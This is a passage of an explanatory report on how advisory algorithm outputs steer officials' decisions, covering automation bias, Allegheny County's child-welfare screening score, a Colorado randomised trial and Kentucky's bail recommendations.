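# When algorithmic advice works as an order: advisory outputs in official decisions and investigations

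## What makes advice work as an order

Public authorities use software to help them make decisions about individuals. A program may pick out benefit claims for a fraud check, match a face in a video still to a name, or recommend that a judge release a defendant before trial. The law or the agency's own rules usually leave the decision to an official, who may accept or reject the program's flag, match, score or recommendation. This makes the output advisory. Lawyers, psychologists and scholars of public administration have studied how free officials are in practice to reject such outputs, and who is accountable when an official follows a wrong one.

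From 2014, job centres in Poland used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups on the basis of 24 pieces of information. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and about 30% of the unemployed were placed in the group to which job centres offered little. Clerks had the final say under the rules, but early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they changed the computer's result in just under 1 case in 100. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many offices the computer's result was in effect the decision, while in others clerks treated the score as one part of a wider assessment. The government moved to abolish the system by the end of 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that the way the government had defined the data to be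 used breached the constitution.

An output's directive force is how much it changes what an official does, compared with what the official would have done without it. An override is a decision that departs from the output. Few overrides suggest strong directive force but do not prove it, since the Polish clerks might have put most people in the same groups anyway. The clerks' reported reasons for following the output are better evidence than the 1 in 100 figure.

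### Three kinds of output

Some outputs, such as a risk score on a benefit claim or on a call about suspected child abuse, help determine which files an investigator opens. Investigators seldom see the other files, and they cannot override the selection for a file they have not seen. Selection can still look harmless, because it comes before any decision about the person.

Other outputs are factual claims about a person, such as that a face belongs to a particular man or that a claimant earned a certain amount in March. The official takes the claim as a premise, so every later step, from the warrant application to the letter demanding repayment, can be wrong even if it is done carefully.

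A recommendation specifies an action, such as release, detention or refusal, so the official can adopt it unchanged. Where the software has a button for accepting the recommendation, clicking it also makes the decision.

Many tools do more than one of these jobs. The Polish profile both described how far someone was from finding work and determined what help they were offered. Officials also turn one kind of output into another, even when the software stays the same. For example, an investigator may read a high risk score, which was meant to select claimants for investigation, as a finding that the claimant cheated.

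### How advice gains force

The best-known way advice comes to work as an order is through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. This bias leads people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because no alarm went off. Much of the early evidence comes from aviation and medicine, where operators work with reliable devices every day. Reliable automation seems to make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The size of the effect also depends on the task, the interface and whether people must account for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

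Anchoring is the tendency of people who see an answer before forming their own to stay close to it. It happens whoever supplied the answer, so it doesn't depend on any special faith in machines. One remedy is to require the official to record a preliminary decision before the software shows its suggestion.

Advice also works more like an order when overriding it takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each figure was labelled "according to the AI", though the researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct one. The extra task made people reject fewer suggestions and let more errors through. It also made them reject fewer correct figures,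 so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, against 66% without the extra task). Making overrides harder therefore reduces both correct and mistaken ones, and whether the result is better depends on how often the tool is wrong and how serious each kind of error is.

Officials also have reason to follow the tool because they can blame it if it is wrong, whereas they bear the blame alone if they override it and make a mistake. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors is consistent with this, as is the view of HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) studied the same system and attributes the clerks' capacity to oversee it to policy, organisation, professional standing and technology, whereas earlier research had looked mainly at the limits of the human mind.

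Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people treat advice as an order. In theory, a hurried person relies more on the machine, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, reports that findings differ and may depend on the task. In an office, lack of time probably acts together with effort and blame. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Spatola argues that productivity targets and approval from above make reliance on the system a rational habit. Spatola also describes experiments in which people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors.

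Finally, an official who does not know why the software flagged a case cannot tell which fact to check. To reject the flag, the official must either reinvestigate the whole case or trust a hunch over the software's output. Explanations have a poor record of solving this problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations.

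### Experiments on deference and prejudice

The most direct test in a public-sector setting found no automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked Dutch citizens to act as members of a school board that could keep only two of three teachers who had finished a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that human consultants had. They told both groups that the score was 95% accurate.

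The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two sources of information always conflicted. Across two studies with a total of 1,509 participants, 11.1% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants, a difference that chance could easily explain. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

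Everyone in these studies saw a score, so the comparison can show whether advice carries more weight because a machine gave it, but not exactly how much weight the advice itself carried. It probably carried little, since almost as many people (9.0% and 7.2%) dismissed the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, as dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. The setting also removed most of the other ways advice can come to work as an order. Accepting the score took no less work than rejecting it, no supervisor was waiting, and the contrary evidence appeared beside the score in the same table. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well.

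Their second study also tested selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits their prejudices. The lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the Moroccan surname El Amrani for others. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her in 8.6% of cases under the Dutch name and 12.3% under the Moroccan one, a difference that was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). Most of the gap came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the score (6.2% against 12.9%). Among those who believed an algorithm had produced it, the rates were 10.6% and 11.6%, although the study was too small to establish a difference between the two sources. The finding is stronger evidence that prejudice affects how people use advice in general than that algorithms increase its effect.

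In a third study, 1,345 Dutch civil servants did the same task in February 2021, and neither bias appeared. The government had resigned weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused families of fraud. The civil servants followed the algorithm's advice less often than the consultants' advice (4.8% against 8.6%) and were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc read this as a real reaction to the scandal, but acknowledge that civil servants answering a government-linked panel may also have wanted to look fair.

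The reviewer also matters in other settings. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets from the US Army's academy at West Point a target identification task that 702 comparable members of the public in nine countries had already done. Participants identified the target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the advice. Their training may explain the difference, but the researchers could not prove this, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. In the emissions experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than people who liked it, while a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

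### How to measure directive force

The easiest figure for an agency to collect is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the output. An agency can learn very little from this rate alone, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a tool recommends action in 200 cases and officials agree in 190 of them, an agreement rate of 95%. If the same officials would have acted in 180 of the 200 cases without the tool, the advice raised the number of actions by 10. If they would have acted in only 60, it raised the number by 130, and most of the people affected would have been left alone without it.

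| Invented example | Strong prior agreement | Weak prior agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the tool recommends action | 200 | 200 |
| Officials act with the advice | 190 | 190 |
| Officials would have acted without it | 180 | 60 |
| Net change | 10 | 130 |
| Individual decisions changed | 10 to 30 | 130 to 150 |

The last row gives a range because advice can also deter officials from following it. In some of the 10 cases where they declined to act, they might have acted if the tool had not irritated them or prompted a closer look. Each such case adds one decision changed away from the advice and requires one more changed towards it.

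Testing whether advice works as an order therefore requires knowing what officials would have decided without it, which an agency's ordinary records do not show. Researchers can find this out by withholding the output in randomly chosen cases, or by asking officials for their own judgment first. Asking first weakens the output's anchoring effect, so the tool looks less influential than it is in normal use. Comparing decisions from before and after a tool's introduction avoids that problem, but the difference also reflects everything else that changed in the meantime.

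Directive force also differs from automation bias. Good advice that corrects a mistaken official has directive force, and such corrections are the reason for buying the tool. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure that isolates the harmful part by counting cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. The parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) instead measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. That rate alone cannot separate undue deference from sound agreement.

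### Why selection confirms itself

Outputs that select cases for investigation raise a further difficulty, because the agency learns the truth only about the people it investigates. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, the tool flags 500, and investigators find fraud in 100 of those. The office can report that one in five flagged claims was fraudulent and that every fraud it uncovered was on the tool's list.

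Both statements would be true whether the tool was excellent or useless. If 1% of the 9,500 unflagged claims are fraudulent, the office has missed 95 and the tool has targeted investigations very well. If 20% are fraudulent, the office has missed 1,900, and choosing claims at random would have worked as well. The office's files would look the same in both cases, so it can only tell them apart by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims.

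The feedback becomes stronger if the office uses its findings to train the next version of the tool. The office checks more of the people who resemble earlier suspects, finds more irregularities among them, and trains the tool on those findings to flag similar people. Investigators can add to the effect even when they act in good faith. Someone who opens a file because it is "high risk" may search it longer and interpret an ambiguous receipt less charitably than in a file drawn at random.

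### Does a human reviewer help?

Governments have mostly responded to these problems by requiring a person in the process. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight, a term central to later legal disputes. Green's first objection is that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Oversight is also difficult because staff must spot the mistakes of software that their agency bought for predicting better than they do.

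A second objection is that the reviewer's presence reassures the public and lawmakers, so a tool that nobody would trust on its own goes into use. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion". Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the score had not dictated it, since the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green asks why a court should use a score that may not change anything.

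A small experiment lends some support to both objections. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe how they had 292 students in Zurich predict other people's results in a mathematics test. When participants had to hand over the decision completely, 66% preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human adviser. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and participants were less likely to correct large errors than small ones.

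When harm follows, blame tends to fall on the reviewer. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility as the front of a car absorbs a crash, protecting those who designed, bought or deployed the system. Green would shift the burden to those people. Under Green's proposal for "institutional oversight", an agency must first justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed human review works. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan before the agency may use the tool. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council already follows such a procedure to decide on surveillance technology.

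The obvious objection is that people do correct machines. Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse claimants of fraud without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. Review may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for fraud accusations. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk score's errors. The laboratory evidence may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas several of the nine relied on paid online workers with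 no stake in the result.

Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is therefore too broad. The proposal still holds, because review can work in one office and fail in another, so an agency ought to test it before relying on it. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not fix a tool whose purpose is unjust. Crootof and colleagues ask what the person is there to do, without arguing for or against human involvement. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected and taking responsibility. Policymakers rarely say which role they want, and a reviewer with the time and information to give reasons may still be badly placed to catch errors.

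### Contested facts and contested law

The errors a reviewer can catch also depend on what is in dispute. Some disputes are about facts, such as whether the man in the video is the man under arrest, or whether a claimant received the income on file. Evidence that is independent of the output, such as an alibi or a payslip, can settle these disputes. A second official looking at the same match adds much less.

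In a dispute over contested law, the parties may agree on the facts, such as what the claimant did or what a grant paid for, but disagree about whether the rule permits the authority to act. More information about the person will not resolve that disagreement. Somebody has to interpret the rule, and has to do so before the software can run. Crootof and colleagues observe that contested concepts are hard to put into code, and that programmers must make a series of choices to encode even a speed limit. Green similarly distinguishes rules with fixed conditions, which software may be able to apply, from open standards, which require discretion.

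The emissions experiment suggests that reviewers are much worse at the second kind of question, even where the answer is not in doubt. Participants corrected 82% of figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected 31% of figures when they had to apply the definitions to see the error, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

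Responsibility also depends on whether the mistake is about the facts of a case or about the law. An official who arrests the wrong person could usually have checked, and can answer for not checking. A clerk often has no authority to change a mistaken reading of the law that is built into the tool or its instructions, and every case the clerk reviews will look correct under that reading. The people who chose the reading are the ones who can answer for it, and in most agencies they never see an individual file.

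## Child abuse calls in Allegheny County: a score that helps decide who is investigated

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports possible child neglect there, the county's child welfare office decides whether to send an investigator to the home. Since August 2016, the staff who make that decision have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that turns a family's government records into a risk score. The county still used it in October 2026, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. Staff consider the score alongside their own experience when they choose between a formal investigation, an offer of services and less intrusive support.

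### From the call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse in the legal sense, such as physical or sexual abuse, and the score does not affect whether these reports are investigated. The county can decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect, truancy or drug use by parents. These discretionary reports made up about 82% of the total after the tool was introduced, and the Allegheny studies of screening decisions cover this group.

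A call worker then checks the caller's account, adds anyone missing from the list of household members, and looks the names up in the county's Data Warehouse (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). In 2017 this database held records from 29 areas of social services (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017). It covers earlier child welfare reports, court cases, time in jail and other contact with county systems. Call workers could read these records before 2016, but the office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, and workers could not review everything.

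Once the file is complete, the worker runs the tool. For each child, it estimates the probability that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. It converts these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker only the highest score in the household. It does not use race as an input. The first version, which ran until November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a repeat report may have little to do with serious abuse or neglect.

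Some scores come with a default decision. Under the rules the county described in April 2024, if a household scores 18 to 20 and has a child under 16, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the number and preselects an investigation. If the household scores 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the software shows a "low-risk protocol" notice and preselects closing the report. In all other cases, workers see the number and nothing is preselected. The county has changed the cut-offs over time.

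Supervisors make the final decision and may override either default. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one. The design therefore makes it easier to investigate too much than too little.

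The first version of the tool labelled the highest-scoring reports "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could override the label if they documented their reasons. In interviews published in 2022, which the county's paper summarises, some call workers said they felt pressure to follow the tool and were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Even so, supervisors declined to investigate 21% of the children whose scores qualified for the label between August 2016 and May 2018, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022).

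Two features of the procedure limit how far the score can act as an order. In the workflow Cheng and colleagues describe, call workers made their own recommendation before running the tool, which protects against anchoring, although the supervisor saw the recommendation and the score together. The county also keeps the score from the investigators and caseworkers who later handle the family. Investigators therefore cannot mistake a high score for a finding against the parents, but the office's decision to investigate may still influence them somewhat.

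### When the scores were wrong

For about the first year and a half, a software fault gave staff some wrong scores. This let researchers study how child protection workers respond to bad advice about real children, an experiment they could not ethically have arranged. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that database queries had sometimes returned a zero where a family did have a record. They recalculated the scores from the stored data and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the "mandatory" label.

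The study first established that the tool had changed decisions. Staff investigated about 45% of discretionary reports both before and after the launch in August 2016, probably because the office investigates as many as its resources allow, but they selected different reports. Among reports whose correct score qualified them for the label, the share investigated rose from 58% in the 19 months before the launch to 71% between August 2016 and December 2017, with a sharp jump in the first month. That is a net change of 13 decisions in every 100. This before-and-after comparison gives only a rough estimate of directive force, and the estimate is rougher still because the fault kept the label off some of these reports.

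Staff investigated 66% of all reports that carried the label on screen, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were more likely to reject a wrong label than a right one, but they still investigated most families with a wrong label. Some of those investigations would have happened anyway. Staff investigated 45% of all reports, and the wrongly labelled ones were probably riskier than average, since most of the errors were small.

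Workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have had the label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

This is good evidence against automation bias in the office, but it does not show that anyone noticed the fault. Workers could read the original records, which still contained the missing entries. A worker who formed a view from those records would end up closer to the correct score without suspecting that the displayed one was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues name access to these records as a key reason for the result. They also note that some recalculated scores differed because a family's information had changed since the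 call, though they think this mattered less than the fault.

A "correct" score in this study is the one the model would have produced from accurate inputs, and it could still be wrong about the child. Later decisions offer a partial check. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Most of the call workers' extra investigations were therefore of families that the officials who made the next decision also thought needed help.

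The workers in the study also had the advantage of having learned to screen calls before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline staff, reports that less experienced workers follow the score more closely than senior colleagues who had done the job without it. If that difference comes from training, the protection that De-Arteaga and colleagues observed will weaken as experienced staff leave. Their data end in December 2017 and do not show how workers who have always had the score would handle a similar fault.

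### Racial gaps with and without the workers

More than half of the reports the county receives involve a Black child, although about 13.5% of its residents are Black. To estimate what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, Cheng and colleagues applied a hypothetical rule to discretionary reports from August 2016 to May 2018. Under this rule, the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. It would have investigated 71% of the Black children in these reports and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points in the decisions made by workers, who had the score but could ignore it.

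In April 2022 the county told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as several identity numbers for one child, and sent a new file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and still found the gap between the rule and the workers.

| Share of children investigated, discretionary reports | Black children (new data) | White children (new data) | Gap (new data) | Gap (first analysis) |
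|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, from January 2015 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool, from August 2016 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9 points |
| Tool alone, hypothetical cut-off of 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |

The size of the result depends on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the tool's "high risk" category began there and because the rule would then investigate roughly as many children as the workers did. They acknowledge that 15 gives the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20. The workers' gap was smaller than the rule's at every cut-off in that range.

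Workers investigated some Black children whom the rule would have left alone and passed over some white children whom it would have investigated, so they did not narrow the gap simply by favouring one group. The researchers watched and interviewed 13 call workers and supervisors in July 2021 and found that they weighed the whole situation, including details of the call, and discounted some of the records that raise a score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) quotes one worker who thought that a prison term ten years earlier had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

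Researchers disagree about what this comparison proves. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) takes it as evidence that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias. Rittenhouse and two colleagues who helped build the tool, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, call the exercise "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compare the office's decisions before and after the launch, using 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points, mainly among high-scoring reports, where the default applies. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

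Both findings can be true. Staff may treat Black and white families more alike with the tool than without it, while decisions based on the tool alone would treat them less alike than staff do in either case. The before-and-after comparison is the better guide to what the county did in 2016. The hypothetical rule matters if anyone proposes to remove workers' discretion or press them to use it less.

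The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the gap fell by less than a point, but the data covered a shorter period and were not adjusted for differences between the reports. A second evaluation by Stanford researchers estimated that the tool and the policy changes that accompanied it removed 32% of the gap in investigations. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), does not mark that figure as statistically significant.

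The gap can also shrink without fewer Black families being investigated. Among reports that called for the "mandatory" label, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations rose for both groups, slightly faster for white children. A gap doesn't prove unfairness by itself, since one group may face more danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to account for this, and estimated that before the tool was introduced, staff were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment.

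### A randomised trial in Colorado

Officials in Larimer County, Colorado, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial, which avoids the problems of comparing different years. Grimon and Mills ran the trial, which covered 4,681 children, from November 2020 to March 2022. They reported it in *Better Together?* (2025) and published revised results in February 2026. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning, discussed new reports and chose by unanimous agreement which families to investigate, about 30% of the total.

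The researchers randomly assigned households to two groups. Teams could see the score for one group, while the same screen showed no score for the other. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a probability below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. Unlike in Allegheny, no score triggered a default. Teams did not have to look at the score, though they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

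To measure the effect on children, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state, which neither the tool's developers nor the teams had seen. They built an index of harm from six types of visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, at about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, although this result alone is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The trial therefore provides real but fairly thin evidence that the score protected children. In the group with scores, the score was temporarily unavailable for 11% of children, and their results resembled those of the group without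 scores, which supports this conclusion.

Surprisingly, the score helped the teams pick out children in danger for reasons it did not capture. The teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the families with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than equivalent children in the other group (by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference at the edge of significance). Investigators, who did not have the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

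The teams' notes suggest an explanation. When teams had a score, they mentioned siblings and custody more often, and for families with a longer history they more often used words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's past, so they could focus more on what had changed. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding the team to consider the family's history.

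The score changed which families got a visit, so it had directive force even though decisions did not follow it more closely. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than they would have under a rule requiring them to investigate high-scoring children. This is only partial evidence against a default like Allegheny's, because a supervisor there can still override it. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute a fall in missed cases, judged by later removals, to high-scoring reports, which are the ones subject to the default.

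The trial's evidence on race is weak. When teams could not see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and when they could, the difference almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. Gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink, by 50% to 80%, but chance could explain those changes. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in their use of statistical software. Allegheny County's September 2023 summary cited a draft as showing a statistically significant 56% reduction in hospitalisation disparities.

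### A forecast of removal, read as a forecast of harm

Nobody has a complete record of which children suffer abuse, so the tool's developers chose an outcome that the county does record, removal by court order. A judge must approve this serious step, so it should indicate danger more reliably than a new phone call does. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment, which means the score contains information about harm.

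Removal is still a decision by officials, and it usually requires a report, an investigation, a caseworker who thinks the child is unsafe and a judge who agrees. A high score therefore counts as correct if the child is removed by mistake, and a low score counts as correct if a child suffers at home and nobody intervenes. As with any tool of this kind, the county's data also tend to confirm the scores, because a low score makes a visit less likely and a family that gets no visit is less likely to lose a child.

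A call worker has to answer a different question, which is whether the current report justifies a visit. Training examples from the Colorado trial, where the model did not use the current allegation, show how much the two answers can differ. A child with no history of contact with the agency may get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

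This makes it hard to say whether the tool or the workers are more accurate. Cheng and colleagues first reported that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%, as judged by later removals and repeat reports. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. The decision to investigate also affects whether a removal or another report follows, so nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice. Stapleton and colleagues also point out that the workers were not trying to predict removals.

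The county has described the score in different ways. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) described it as the likelihood that a child "will later experience a foster care placement". The county's web page in October 2026 called it the likelihood "of a child experiencing harm within two years". The first description is closer to what the model calculates. A parent or a new call worker could easily think the second means that a high score forecasts abuse.

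An investigator can test an allegation by visiting the home, speaking to the child and calling a teacher. These checks can't show that the score is wrong, because it estimates how likely a court is to take a particular action in the next two years. Even if the investigator clears the parents, the records that produced the high score remain and can raise the score again if someone makes another report.

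### Critics, the county's reply and the families

A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, found that 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a local campaign page, lists much of the criticism of the Allegheny tool. In an article listed there, the ACLU objects to "policy hidden in an algorithm". The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organisation, wrote that data analysis had confirmed the tool's bias. The Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department had been scrutinising the tool and that the tool might flag parents with disabilities.

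The ACLU's phrase fits the design, because somebody chose to predict removal, to give each household the score of its highest-scoring child, and to set the default at 18. Each choice helps decide which families get a visit, but call workers cannot reconsider them when a report comes in. The cut-off also affected Black and white children unequally. In the corrected data for 2016 to 2018, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores that called for the "mandatory" label.

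The choice of records may also disadvantage poor families, because a family that relies on public services appears in more county records than one that pays for private help. The first version of the tool used records of public assistance and public mental health care, and the second dropped the public assistance records. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were no more likely to investigate high-scoring families from poor neighbourhoods than those from richer ones. But their test covered only how staff responded to the score, so it cannot show whether poverty had raised the score in the first place.

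In a 2024 paper, the county replies that the tool has improved screening and reduced racial disparities, and that workers retain their discretion. It says workers screened inconsistently before 2016, when they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and passed over one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county measures risk here by the tool's own standard, so the comparison assumes part of what critics dispute. The county also discusses a 2022 study in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others gave mostly negative views of the tool. Some feared more surveillance, and some wanted the money to go to families. The county writes that their concerns "did not appear justified" and notes that the researchers had not shown them the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence does counter the claim that the tool made disparities worse, but it has little bearing on whether the county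 should search a family's records in this way or spend the money on the tool.

The county accepted some criticism from its own staff. Call workers had told researchers that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighed them, and some reran it with slightly altered information to find out. In 2024 the county planned new training, feedback on overrides, and possibly separate scores for different outcomes instead of a single score.

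Families have less information about the score than the call workers did. The county's public page on the tool mentions no procedure for parents to see their score, correct the records behind it or contest the result. Investigators cannot tell parents the score because the county does not show it to investigators.

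## Bail recommendations in Kentucky: how advice changes what judges do

Kentucky judges already had a risk score when the state legislature attached a recommendation to it in June 2011, so researchers could measure the recommendation's effect separately from the score's. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects in Allegheny County, which launched its score and default decisions together.

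The recommendation concerned bail, the conditions on which a person can leave jail between arrest and trial. If a judge sets money bail, a defendant who cannot pay it stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial. The law's aim is the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. A pretrial risk score helps judges predict this by estimating how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

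### A checklist and a phone call

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky calculated the score from 12 yes-or-no questions. A defendant received seven points for a new charge while another case was pending, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions, two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse, two for having no verified local address and one for having no verified means of support. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant with all five had 14 points and was high risk, but a verified means of support would have reduced the total to 13 and the rating to moderate.

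Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, a court employee phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The employee could tell the judge the risk level but not the number of points, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had yet reviewed the charge.

The 2011 law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation if they gave a reason, but a few words to a court employee, such as "flight risk", were enough.

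The legislature chose the cut-off score for recommending release without money bail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet before the law judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature set it far higher because it wanted fewer people in jail, but it could have used the same checklist with a cut-off of 2 to increase the jail population.

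### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared decisions in about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

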